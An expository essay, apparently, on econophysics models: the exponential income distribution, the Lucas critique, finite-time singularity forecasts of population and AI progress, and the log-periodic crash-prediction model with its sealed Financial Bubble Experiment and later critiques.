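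The curve fits well for one with a single adjustable number, but it is less clear that it fits best. The economist Markus Schneider objected in *Revisiting the thermal and superthermal two-class distribution of incomes* (2015) that the physicists relied on graphs, which don't establish that their curve fits better than reasonable alternatives.

A bigger problem for the claim that the law is universal is that inequality varies widely between countries. If individual incomes are exponential and spouses' incomes are unrelated, the Gini coefficient for couples has to be 0.375, whatever the average income. The coefficient for American families stayed close to that value from 1947 to 1994, and the average for North America and western Europe is also close to it. But the coefficient is in the mid-0.20s in the Nordic countries and above 0.5 in many Latin American countries. Yakovenko and Rosser attribute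 the differences to history, politics and social conditions, none of which appear in the exchange model.

The curve also leaves out the power-law tail, the part of the distribution that has changed most. The tail's share of US income rose from 4 percent in 1983 to 20 percent in 2000, and this drove the increase in inequality. The stable 97 percent would therefore be of little help in forecasting inequality.

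### Income is produced

Gallegati and colleagues object that income in an industrial economy "is most definitely not conserved", because it comes from production. A baker who buys a better oven can earn more without anyone else earning less. A model that only redistributes a fixed total can't represent such gains, which make up most of economic growth.

Drăgulescu and Yakovenko had partly anticipated the objection. Their model tracks money, which ordinary people can pass on but not print, and they warned that material wealth is not conserved. Their simulated firms make products, but payments for those products don't change the total amount of money.

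McCauley sides with the economists, calling conservation of money a "silly assumption" today because banks create and destroy money through credit. McCauley also says that most of the leading econophysics groups don't make this assumption. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko answer that a loan creates a debt equal to the new money, so the total stays constant if debts count as negative money. This is sound accounting, but it makes the model's predictions depend on how much people can borrow. With an average of $1,000 and a debt limit of $800 per person, the curve is still exponential, but it starts at −$800 and T rises to $1,800. With no debt limit, the distribution never stops spreading. Yakovenko and Rosser acknowledge that real economies have no effective limit on total debt.

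A simpler difficulty is that the exchange model describes money, which is a stock, while the tax data measure income, which is a flow. Yakovenko and Rosser recognise this and derive the income curve separately. If each person's income changes by random dollar amounts that don't depend on how much they earn, with a slight downward drift on average, the distribution is again exponential, and nothing has to be conserved. If the changes are instead proportional to income, as they tend to be for people who live on investments, the distribution is a power law. Yakovenko and Rosser also show that a workplace hierarchy produces exponential incomes if each rank has a fixed fraction of the number of people in the rank below and pays a fixed amount more.

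So the economists' objection rules out money exchange as an explanation of incomes, but the pattern remains. The remaining explanations give the same curve, so the fit can't show which is right. Records that follow the same people from year to year could, because they would show whether raises depend on income. In Japan, where data on top taxpayers were public, researchers confirmed that income changes at the top were proportional to income. Yakovenko and Rosser wrote in 2009 that such data were generally not public for the majority of earners. Knowing which explanation is right matters to a government that wants to reduce inequality, since changing promotion and pay scales would alter the hierarchy model's curve, but the exchange model doesn't include them.

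### When people respond to the model

Even a correct mechanism can stop working once somebody acts on it. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a relation estimated under one policy may no longer hold when people respond to a new one, an objection known as the Lucas critique.

The standard example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 6 percent when inflation is what people expect, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. People have long expected 2 percent inflation, so whenever inflation reaches 6 percent, unemployment falls to 4 percent. A government that sees this record might decide to keep inflation at 6 percent. Workers and firms then come to expect 6 percent inflation and build it into wages, and unemployment returns to 6 percent. The data were accurate, but they came from a period when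 people expected 2 percent inflation.

In a model of opinion, the parameter J, which sets how strongly people copy each other, has the same weakness. Researchers might measure J on a social network, but users might then copy each other less after learning that bots had inflated the apparent majority.

Publishing a forecast can also change what it predicts. This could happen under the copying rule if people couldn't see the true split and responded to a published poll instead. When J/T is 0.5, a poll that reports 80 to 20 for A produces a split of 65 to 35, and only a poll of 50 to 50 turns out to be right. When J/T is 1.5, a poll of 93 to 7 for either A or B produces the split it reports. A pollster could publish either and be right, so the poll's accuracy would not be evidence of the pollster's knowledge.

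The Black-Scholes formula, which dates from 1973, prices options on the assumption that price changes follow a bell curve. In the 1980s many funds used it to work out how much stock to sell as the market fell, in order to limit their losses. The formula did not account for the effect of those sales on prices. In October 1987 the US market fell 23 percent in a day. In *Economics needs a scientific revolution* (2008), Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, a physicist at the hedge fund Capital Fund Management, blames the crash on this use of the formula and finds it ironic that a model with no crashes in it destabilised the market. Economists still dispute how much of the fall this selling explains, but it clearly pushed prices down further.

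Economists' objections apply more to some physics-style models than to others, depending mainly on whether people can learn of a model's claim and whether acting on it would make it false.

| Claim | How people could respond | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Date of a market crash | Sell before the date | High |
| Support an opinion needs in order to win | Recruit stubborn supporters, which moves the threshold | High |
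| Size of an epidemic | Stay at home | High |
| Square-root law of price impact | Trade in different sizes, which the formula already covers | Low |
| Cubic tail of stock returns | Not much, as it gives no date or direction | Low, unless trading rules change |

The exponential curve for money falls somewhere in between. It holds under many changes in how people trade, but a policy can change it even if nobody has heard of the model. When Drăgulescu and Yakovenko added a tax on every transaction and shared the proceeds equally, fewer people ended up with almost no money.

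### The charge against economics

Physicists reply that economists are in no position to criticise others for unrealistic mechanisms. Bouchaud wrote during the financial crisis that economics treats rational behaviour and efficient markets as axioms, and recalled an economist saying that these concepts "supersede any empirical observation". The models behind mortgage investments underestimated the chance that many borrowers would default at once. He added that standard theory could not explain how a small disturbance could become a crash.

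Bouchaud's criticism of economics draws on statements by some of the field's prominent figures. In *Econophysics*, Bouchaud (2019) recalls Lucas's 2003 declaration that economists had solved the central problem of preventing depressions. After the 2008 financial crisis, Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank, said that policymakers had felt abandoned by conventional tools. Roehner lists economists from Joseph Schumpeter in 1933 to Paul Krugman in 2009 who found their discipline's achievements disappointing.

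The charge also weakens the usual remedy for the Lucas critique, which is to build models from people's underlying preferences, on the assumption that policy doesn't change these. A model that gets the preferences wrong can fail after a policy change just as other models can. Shalizi calls standard economics false because experiments show that people don't calculate as it requires and do care about fairness, but still considers it a tolerable approximation where decisions are simple, much as classical physics is false but works well for many purposes. Physicists who ignore standard economics often replace it with something worse.

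The failures of economics also don't show that physics-style models succeed. *Does economics need a scientific revolution?* (2009), a reply to Bouchaud, argued that physicists had no working alternative to offer and that economics needed accurate measurement more than a revolution. McCauley predicted that standard economic theory would eventually disappear from universities and boardrooms, but it remains in both. In *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"*, Ormerod (2016) found that economists still didn't accept physicists' work because physicists neglected the economics literature and used weak statistics. Ormerod did see openings for physicists, including developing a better model than the rational agent for how people behave online and studying the role of networks in booms and recessions.

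Bouchaud's more recent defence is modest. *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) describes econophysics as above all a style of inquiry that starts from robust facts and uses toy models to organise them. A toy model can be useful for this without being true. But anyone who uses one to choose a policy needs it to hold after the policy changes, and organising past facts doesn't test that.

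### When the parts are AI models

Shalizi's objection to the minority game is the easiest to answer when the agents are AIs. Researchers can give a model the same prompt thousands of times, wipe its memory after each trial and record what it chooses, which nobody can do with a person. De Marzo and colleagues did this when they fitted the copying curve, and the check was useful because one model didn't follow the curve. Inspecting a model's weights helps less, because there are billions of them and nobody can simply read a copying rule off them.

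The complaint about statistics returns in another form when data are easy to generate. Shalizi notes that physicists who work with simulations can usually fix an unsatisfactory result by running the simulation longer, so they have little need for better analysis. Ten thousand runs of one prompt give a very precise estimate for that prompt but almost no information about how results vary between prompts. A hundred runs on each of a hundred different prompts would be far better for measuring that variation.

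Whether a conservation law applies depends on what the agents exchange. If they trade computing credits from a fixed pool that only the operator can increase, the total is conserved more strictly than money is in an economy. With symmetric transfers, about one agent in ten would then end up with less than a tenth of the average balance. But an agent that passes on information or code still has it, so the gas model doesn't apply to those exchanges.

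The derivation of the exponential also multiplies P(m) by P(m′), which treats the two parties as independent. Copies of one AI model may not be. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance that 50 fail on the same day is practically zero. If the failures come from a shared flaw that the same input sets off in every agent, the chance that all 1,000 fail that day is 1 percent. Bouchaud found the same mistake of assuming independence in the mortgage models, and it is easier to make with agents that are copies of one another.

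The Lucas critique applies to AI agents mainly because people change them. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn from a published forecast unless the forecast reaches it through its prompt, memory or a web search. But companies replace their models every few months, and a number measured on one may be wrong for the next. The critical group size that De Marzo and colleagues measured, for example, was about 30 for Llama 3 70B but 80 for GPT-4o. An operator who switched from Llama to GPT-4o could therefore no longer assume that a group of 50 was too large to agree. The shape of the curve also fitted newer models, so an operator can reasonably keep the equation as a working hypothesis and remeasure its constants whenever the model, the prompt or the tools change.

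Developers can also respond to the measurement. If a published test shows that agents copy one another too readily, a developer may train its next model on similar questions. The measured copying would fall, but agents might copy as much as before when they review each other's code or work together on a long task. To find out, researchers would have to measure copying in tasks the developer didn't train on.

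## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

If a population, an economy or a technology grows faster as it gets bigger, the curve that describes its growth can reach infinity at a definite time, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Forecasters can estimate the date by fitting such a curve to past data. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the curve must stop being accurate before then. Forecasters have still published such dates since 1960, first for human population and recently for AI.

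### How growth reaches infinity

In exponential growth, the amount added each year is proportional to the size N, so dN/dt = aN. The size doubles at fixed intervals and never becomes infinite. Now suppose that growth per head also rises with size:

dN/dt = aN^(1+k), with k above zero.

Dividing both sides by N^(1+k) and integrating shows that N^(−k) falls by ka every year. A quantity that falls by the same amount every year must reach zero, and when N^(−k) is zero, N is infinite. Writing t_c for the date when this happens, the solution is

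N = [ka(t_c − t)]^(−1/k).

For any positive k, the curve reaches infinity after 1/(k × the starting growth rate) years. If growth starts at 2 percent a year, that takes 50 years when k is 1 and 500 years when k is 0.1.

When k is 1, N is inversely proportional to the time left. This is hyperbolic growth, and each doubling takes half the time left. A population of 1 billion with 200 years left reaches 2 billion after 100 years, 4 billion after 150 and 8 billion after 175. Exponential growth with the same first doubling time reaches only 4 billion after 200 years.

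### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. He had also trained as a magician in Austria, according to MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*. With two students he applied hyperbolic growth to humanity. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, reasoned that crowding harms most species because individuals compete for food. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may cope better with hazards and grow faster per head. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the curve

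N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The estimates deviated from the fitted curve by about 7 percent. An exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a k of 1.01 in the growth equation, so the curve was almost exactly hyperbolic.

The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026. The paper's title put doomsday on Friday, 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) that the exact day was a joke. The paper gives an error of 5.5 years either way.

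The table compares the formula with what happened. The last column is a baseline that starts from the 3 billion people alive in 1960 and assumes constant growth of 1.5 percent a year, the formula's growth rate for 1960.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Constant growth (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 7.3 |

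For the first day of 2026 the formula gives 205 billion.

The equation was less accurate than its reputation suggests. MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections were relatively accurate from the 1960s to the 1980s and began to falter around 1993. *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), which relays a report in The Independent, adds that the equation beat most demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s and came up in a US Supreme Court abortion case in 1971. But when the world reached 4 billion people in 1974, the formula gave 3.5 billion. Brad Willms of Bishop's University also found the population ahead of the formula's schedule that year, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* The formula matched the real figure around 1994 only because its curve, which had been too low, was by then rising too fast. Beating the demographers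 of the time is a real achievement, but constant growth does slightly better than the formula in 1975, about as well in 2000 and far better in 2020.

The formula was bound to fail eventually, because it implies that by the end of 2025 the population would be doubling in less than six months, which is shorter than a pregnancy. It failed decades earlier because birth rates fell. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) points out that population growth peaked in the 1960s. According to Cohen, von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

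In November 1960 a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who was pregnant again in middle age, wrote to von Foerster after reading about the forecast in a magazine. She argued that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation "would soon be regulated". The equation had no variable for women's control over how many children they had. MacEachern found her letter in von Foerster's archive, along with a reply agreeing with everything she wrote.

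Another forecast in the paper did much better. Von Foerster and his students expected technology to keep feeding people for at least three more generations, though many at the time feared otherwise. The article *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) credits them with getting this mostly right.

### Was it meant as a prediction?

*Science* marked the anniversary with Javier Birchenall's *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026), which covers the model's innovation, early successes and failure. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) objects that Birchenall overlooks the humour. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, says von Foerster wanted to show that extrapolating from a fixed model is hopeless when people can adapt, and to urge people to limit births before finite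 resources did.

The paper supports much of this. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, and the paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. The world's birth rate has since roughly halved without any central control.

Readers in 1960 could not easily tell how serious von Foerster was. Time magazine contrasted his "earnest and scholarly equations" with the revelations of mystics. He defended the paper against critics in *Science* without admitting to a joke. He wrote a withering rebuttal to one letter and had to revise it in a hurry when the editors told him the letter was a joke.

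Rocha is probably right about the intention, but someone weighing a similar forecast today can ignore that intention. The equation fitted nearly two thousand years of data to within about 7 percent, but within 60 years its prediction was off by a factor of more than three.

### A date that keeps moving

The stated error of 5.5 years was far too small, because it covered only the uncertainty in the curve's parameters and left out the chance that the form of the curve was wrong. Even if the form is right, the error looks too small, since *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a singularity around 2100 also fits reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17.

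A simple calculation shows how unstable the date is. On a hyperbola, the population multiplied by the time left until the singularity is constant, so any two points determine the singularity's date. The world had 3 billion people in 1960 and 4 billion in 1974, and solving 3(t_c − 1960) = 4(t_c − 1974) puts the singularity in 2016.

| Population growth | Period | Implied singularity |
|---|---|---|
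| 1 to 2 billion | 1804–1927 | 2050 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 1927–1960 | 2026 |
| 3 to 4 billion | 1960–1974 | 2016 |
| 4 to 5 billion | 1974–1987 | 2039 |
| 5 to 6 billion | 1987–1999 | 2059 |
| 6 to 8.06 billion | 1999–2023 | 2093 |

If growth were hyperbolic, the date in the last column would stay roughly constant. Instead, starting in 1974, it moved 77 years later in only 49 years. Von Foerster happened to write when the two most recent milestones pointed to 2026.

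The milestones up to 1999 come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). The physicists behind the stock market crash model looked for singularities in population, world output and six stock indices. Their simplest population fit put the singularity in 2078. Adding oscillations like those in the crash model gave 2056, with a slightly worse fit at 2079. They then repeated the fitting on eight versions of the data, dropping points from either end, and settled on 2052, give or take 10 years. Seven versions agreed reasonably well. The other gave clearly different results. It stopped in 1970, so it held the data a forecaster would have had at the peak of population growth.

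Johansen and Sornette knew that growth had been slowing for 30 years. They argued that real singularities are always rounded off, much as a phase transition is blurred in a finite system, and that the slowdown showed humanity was entering the transition to a new regime. This could be true, but it leaves very little that could count against the theory, since both faster and slower growth would support a singularity. They also made a more specific forecast, that the Dow Jones index would be between 36,000 and 40,000 in 2018–2020. It passed 36,000 in 2021 and 40,000 in 2024.

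David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) applied the growth equation to world output since 10,000 BCE. Roodman added random shocks, so the model produces a spread of dates, with a median of 2047. The spread represents uncertainty better than a single date would. But shocks that come and go at random are a poor description of a lasting change such as the fall in birth rates, which made population depart from its curve.

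The latest refit, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025), plots 1/N against time, where N is population. On this plot, a hyperbola becomes a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. The line is straight only from about 1700 to 2000, and when extended it reaches zero in 2030. Before 1700, growth followed a much slower curve with a singularity in 3130. The 1960 paper claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, but with Yakovenko's data he would have missed by more than a thousand years.

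Since 2000 the points have bent away from the line. To describe the bend, Yakovenko borrows a formula from quantum physics:

N = 2.63 × 10¹¹ / √[(2030 − t)² + 32²].

The 32 years keep the denominator above zero, so the predicted population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. The prediction has merit because Yakovenko published it in advance, with numbers and dates that can turn out wrong.

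The forecast may already be too low. DeGeurin gives the UN's current figure as around 8.3 billion, which is above the forecast peak four years before that peak is due, though the World Bank series that Yakovenko uses runs slightly lower. The later part of the forecast requires the world to go from gaining about 70 million people a year to losing an average of 75 million a year. The UN's 2024 projections put the peak at about 10.3 billion, in the 2080s.

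The forecast decline comes more from the choice of formula than from the data. Yakovenko's curve is symmetrical, so population has to fall after 2030 as fast as it rose before. Sergei Kapitza had earlier rounded off the same hyperbola with a formula that makes population level off and never fall. Yakovenko rejects that version because it puts the fastest growth at the singularity date, 2030, but growth was fastest around 2000. That is a fair objection to Kapitza, but it doesn't show that the decline must mirror the rise, and past hyperbolic growth can't determine what follows it.

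### Whether AI could restart the feedback

The feedback behind these curves is more credible than the dates they predict. For most of history, more people meant more inventions, which meant more food and so more people. The loop broke when richer people began having fewer children, because extra income no longer produced extra inventors at the old rate. Machines took over much of the labour but did not invent anything. AI systems that do research could restore the loop. Income would pay for computers to run AI researchers, whose discoveries would raise income. Growth could then accelerate until something else became scarce.

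Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, examined a faster version in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The number of chips stays fixed, and AI systems improve the software they run on. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1, progress speeds up.

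The condition follows from the growth equation. Let C be the total research effort so far, and let software efficiency be proportional to C^r. If AI systems do all the research, the amount done each year is proportional to software efficiency, so dC/dt = aC^r. This is the equation for hyperbolic-type growth, with k = r − 1.

| r | Each doubling of C takes | Time to infinity if the first doubling takes a year |
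|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer than the last | Never |
| 1 | The same time | Never |
| 1.1 | 7% less time | 15 years |
| 1.2 | 13% less time | 7.7 years |
| 2 | Half the time | 2 years |

In a companion paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At the bottom of that range progress slows down, while at the top the growth curve reaches infinity in little more than a year. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still not know which will happen.

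The calculation also assumes that research needs only AI researchers. They also need chips to run experiments, and the number of chips is fixed. If doubling software efficiency raised useful research by only 41 percent (a factor of the square root of 2), the exponent in the equation would be r/2 and the threshold for r would rise from 1 to 2. Easy discoveries may also run out, which would lower r as research continues. Training a new model takes weeks or months, which limits the speed of the loop much as the length of pregnancy limits population growth.

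None of this refutes the argument, because a loop that stops well short of infinity could still compress many years of progress into one or two. The argument supports the claim that progress accelerates if r is above the required value, and researchers can test that by measuring r. To forecast a date, they would also need to know when AI can do nearly all of the research, how long the first doubling takes and how r changes.

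### Dates fitted to AI progress

Another approach ignores the mechanism and extrapolates measured progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months more recently.

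A quantity with a constant doubling time grows exponentially and never reaches infinity. The timelines forecast published with *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress, included a version in which each doubling of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes seven months, the series 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … adds up to 70 months, and the time horizon is then infinite. This total doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so the date is the same whether AI can initially handle one-minute tasks or one-hour tasks.

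It is reasonable to expect acceleration. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills. An infinite time horizon also makes sense, unlike an infinite population, because it only means that the success rate stays above one half however long the task is.

The date, however, depends almost entirely on two numbers that the data barely determine. Counting from March 2025, the singularity falls in these years:

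| Each doubling is shorter by | First doubling takes 7 months | First doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2036 | 2031 |
| 10% | 2031 | 2028 |
| 15% | 2029 | 2027 |

The first three doublings take 21 months if the doubling time stays constant, and 19 months if each doubling is 10 percent shorter than the last. Measurement errors are much larger than this two-month difference. In February 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent range from 6 to 98 hours. The top of that range is four doublings above the bottom, which is 16 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The range was so wide partly because the model could already do most of METR's tasks, and longer tasks are expensive to build.

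The population milestones suggest a simple way to check such forecasts. Each time METR publishes a new measurement, a forecaster can recalculate the date of the singularity and publish it beside the earlier dates. If the date holds steady through several rounds, that is evidence of real acceleration, while repeated moves to a later date are a sign that growth no longer follows the curve.

Even if the predicted date stayed the same as new data came in, that would not show that AI was speeding up its own development. AI companies have also been spending more on chips every year, and progress driven by spending slows when spending slows. To tell the two causes apart, researchers could give successive AI models the same research problems and the same number of chips, and measure how much each model improves the software.

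## Warnings of market crashes

Before Johansen and Sornette looked for a singularity in world population, they worked with Olivier Ledoit on a formula for predicting when stock markets would crash, called the log-periodic power law singularity (LPPLS) model. Sornette's group later tested it in an unusually open way, by publishing sealed forecasts.

### From imitation to a formula

Geraskin and Fantazzini (2011), in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know about Log Periodic Power Laws*, set out the derivation, which assumes two kinds of trader. Some traders copy their neighbours, much as in the copying rule for opinions, and stronger copying makes a mass sale more likely. The others are rational and know this, so they hold the asset only if its price rises fast enough to make up for the risk.

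Let h be the chance of a crash per unit of time, if none has happened yet, and let κ be the share of the price that a crash would wipe out. The price p must then satisfy

d(ln p)/dt = κh.

If a crash would cut the price by 25 percent and has a 4 percent chance of happening this month, the price must rise by about 1 percent this month. If the chance doubles, the required rise doubles too.

The model assumes that the risk of a crash, h, goes to infinity at a critical time t_c (a finite-time singularity). The price accelerates as t_c approaches but stays finite. A crash is most likely at t_c, though it can come earlier or not at all. Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010) estimate in *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* that about a third of bubbles end smoothly.

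The oscillations come from an assumption about who copies whom. In the original derivation, traders form a hierarchy of small groups inside larger ones, and on such a network the risk of a crash swings up and down as it grows. Yan and colleagues also offer another explanation, a contest between traders who follow the trend and investors who sell when they think the price is too high. The full formula is

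ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^β {1 + C cos[ω ln(t_c − t) + φ]}.

| Parameter | What it sets |
|---|---|
| A | The logarithm of the price at the critical time |
| B | The size of the rise before then (B is negative in a bubble) |
| β | How suddenly the rise steepens: late and sharply near 0, hardly at all near 1 |
| t_c | The critical time |
| C | The size of the oscillations |
| ω | How closely the oscillations follow one another |
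| φ | Whether their peaks come a little earlier or later |

Each oscillation is shorter than the last by a factor of e^(2π/ω). When ω is 6.28, close to the average Sornette found in past bubbles, that factor is about 2.7. If one peak comes 365 days before the critical time, the next three come 134, 49 and 18 days before it.

A curve like this fits easily because almost any long rise in a price has some curvature and a few dips. The analyst can bend the trend with β, move the oscillations onto the dips with ω and φ, and choose where the data begin. Geraskin and Fantazzini warn that the fitting software often gets stuck, because many different sets of parameters each fit better than any set close to them. Users therefore accept only fits whose parameters fall within certain ranges. Sornette and Johansen (2001), in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, give ranges of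 0.1 to 0.8 for β and 6 to 9 for ω, which they took from earlier crashes.

### Forecasts under seal

In November 2009, Sornette's group at ETH Zurich began the Financial Bubble Experiment to test whether it could recognise bubbles before they ended and forecast their ends better than chance. The group used advance forecasts rather than past data because researchers keep adjusting their methods (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010, *The Financial Bubble Experiment*).

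The group wrote each forecast in a document and kept it secret, which prevented traders from spoiling the forecast by selling early. The group published only the document's digital fingerprint, a string of characters computed from the file. Changing a single letter would change the string, so anyone could check later that the forecast was the original. An outside server recorded the date. The group promised to reveal every forecast after about six months, including the failures.

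To choose its forecasts, the group fitted the formula to thousands of price series each week, over many periods. The spread of the critical times gave a window that was supposed to contain the end of the bubble with 90 percent probability. The fits were acceptable for 69 of the 212 periods tried on the Brazilian stock index, but for only 11 of 619 on an index of European corporate bonds.

| Asset | 90 percent window | What happened |
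|---|---|---|
| Brazilian stock index (Ibovespa) | 19 Oct to 17 Dec 2009 | Growth stopped inside the window; an 11 percent fall came about two weeks after it |
| Merrill Lynch index of European corporate bonds | 11 Oct 2009 to 9 Feb 2010 | Growth slowed from 20 to 9.1 percent a year, one to two months before the forecast |
| Gold | 13 Oct 2009 to 7 Sept 2010 | The price fell 13 percent in 68 days, starting inside the window |
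| Cotton | 5 Dec 2009 to 9 Apr 2010 | The price fell 12 percent in 32 days inside the window, then rebounded |

Sornette and colleagues counted their forecasts for Brazil and gold as successes and conceded that the bond bubble had already ended when they made their forecast. Cotton fell in the middle of the forecast window, but it had fallen about as far several times in the previous year, and its price soon climbed again. They called the cotton forecast a partial success "(or failure)" and suggested that they had caught a "baby" bubble inside a larger one that was still growing. ETH Zurich's press release, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), reported less carefully that all four assets had shown a clear change.

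The result depends on how cotton is counted, and the forecasters themselves couldn't classify it. If each window had a 90 percent chance of being right, two or fewer successes out of four would happen only about 5 percent of the time, which would suggest that the windows were too narrow. Three or fewer would happen 34 percent of the time, which is no cause for concern.

They couldn't classify it because they had not defined success beforehand, as they acknowledged. A bubble could end in a crash or just level off. After the event they looked at the largest fall in price, the share of days on which the price rose, and a smoothed growth rate. Falls of this size are weak evidence because they are common. A price that moves at random, with no trend and a yearly volatility of 20 percent, will fall at least 11 percent from a peak within six months about seven times in ten. Sealing the forecasts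 stopped the group from changing them, but the group could still choose how to score them. A fairer test would have set similar windows for assets in which the formula found no bubble, and asked someone to score both sets without knowing which was which.

The group continued with seven assets in a second round (2010) and 27 in a third. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) gave forecast windows for 25 of those 27 and later marked most of them as successes, on a scale they described as "somewhat subjective". But at least 20 of the 27 assets had a major fall within three days of 10 November 2010, the last day of data used in the forecasts. Because stocks, metals and crops all dropped together, forecasting that drop would be impressive but closer to one success than to 20.

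### What outsiders found

Two groups of researchers tested the formula on past crashes. Brée and Joseph (2013), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, examined 11 crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Only seven had parameters in the ranges that Johansen and Sornette had specified after studying earlier crashes. Brée and Joseph found that the formula could have predicted the index's large fall in the global financial crisis, but concluded that the mechanism proposed for the formula does not underlie it.

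Gustavsson, Levén and Sjögren (2016), in *The timing of the popping*, were more favourable. They fitted the formula to a selection of historical bubbles and mostly got accurate end dates, although the dates depended heavily on when they made the prediction. They complained that earlier studies had reported only successes, and proposed treating the forecast date as the start of a period in which bad news could burst the bubble. That may be a sensible way to think about bubbles, but it gives the forecast no deadline, and if no crash follows, one can always say that no bad news arrived.

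Both studies started from known crashes or bubbles, so they don't show how often the signature appears before calm periods. A signature that appears before seven of 11 crashes is worthless if it appears equally often before calm periods, but valuable if it appears before only one in 50. Measuring how often it gives a false alarm requires fitting the formula to prices that contain no bubble.

### Signatures in shuffled data

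The economists Chang and Feigenbaum had raised a related objection in 2006. Geraskin and Fantazzini report that the two compared the crash model with an ordinary random walk, using daily price changes, and found that the random walk explained the data better. Lin, Ren and Sornette replied with a revised model in which the price keeps returning to the curve. This let users test a fitted curve by measuring the gap between it and the actual price each day. If the revised model is right, the gap should keep shrinking back towards zero, but if the price is a random walk, they would expect the gap to wander. The augmented Dickey-Fuller test measures how strongly the gap is pulled back, with more negative scores meaning a stronger pull. According to the standard table, a wandering series scores below −2.57 only 1 percent of the time. Many users declare a signature when their fit passes this test.

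The table applies to raw data, but the gap is what remains after a computer has fitted a curve as closely as possible to the price. Such a curve will stay near almost any price, so the gap will tend to hover around zero even if the price moves at random.

To measure how bad the problem is, Grobys (2025), in *Log-periodicity*, made 1,000 artificial price histories by drawing at random, with repeats, from the monthly returns of the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2022. This keeps the sizes of the market's moves but destroys their order, so any accelerating oscillation in the artificial data is an accident. Grobys then fitted the formula to every history, ran the usual test, and repeated the exercise with daily S&P 500 returns from 1980 to 1986 and with gold futures.

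| Data | Artificial histories with a signature (should be 1%) | Artificial histories that scored better than the real one |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, monthly | 84.8% | 60% |
| S&P 500, daily | 82.8% | 81% |
| Gold futures, daily | 81.0% | 6% |

The last column gives a fair test because it compares the real prices with artificial ones fitted the same way. By this test, the S&P 500 shows no signature in either sample, and gold shows a marginal one. The daily sample ends 202 trading days before the crash of October 1987, the kind of event the model was built for. Grobys cautions that a single test on seven years of data could miss a bubble that formed near the end, so the result doesn't rule one out.

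These figures seem incompatible with a 2014 study by Lin, Ren and Sornette, in which only 0.2 percent of the artificial series showed false signatures. They generated the series with GARCH, a standard model in which calm and volatile periods alternate. Grobys argues that GARCH imitates real markets poorly, but this probably isn't the main reason for the difference. The results hardly changed when Grobys drew blocks of consecutive monthly returns, which keeps some of the calm and volatile periods together.

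A more likely reason is that the two studies treated bad fits differently. Lin and colleagues fitted the curve first and then discarded every fit with parameters outside the accepted ranges. Grobys restricted the parameters to the ranges during fitting, so a fit that would otherwise have fallen outside ended at the boundary and still counted. Lin and colleagues also required ω to be at least 6, while Grobys allowed 5, and more than half of the artificial monthly histories gave values below 6. The higher minimum can't explain the whole difference, since at least a third of the artificial daily histories would have met it and also passed the test. Running both procedures on the same artificial data would show how much each difference matters.

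Grobys's criticism applies to anyone who forces a fit into the accepted ranges and then checks the result against the standard table. It does not apply to researchers who calculate their own threshold from shuffled data, as Grobys did, or to sealed forecasts, which are tested against later prices. It also does not undermine the general idea that imitation inflates bubbles.

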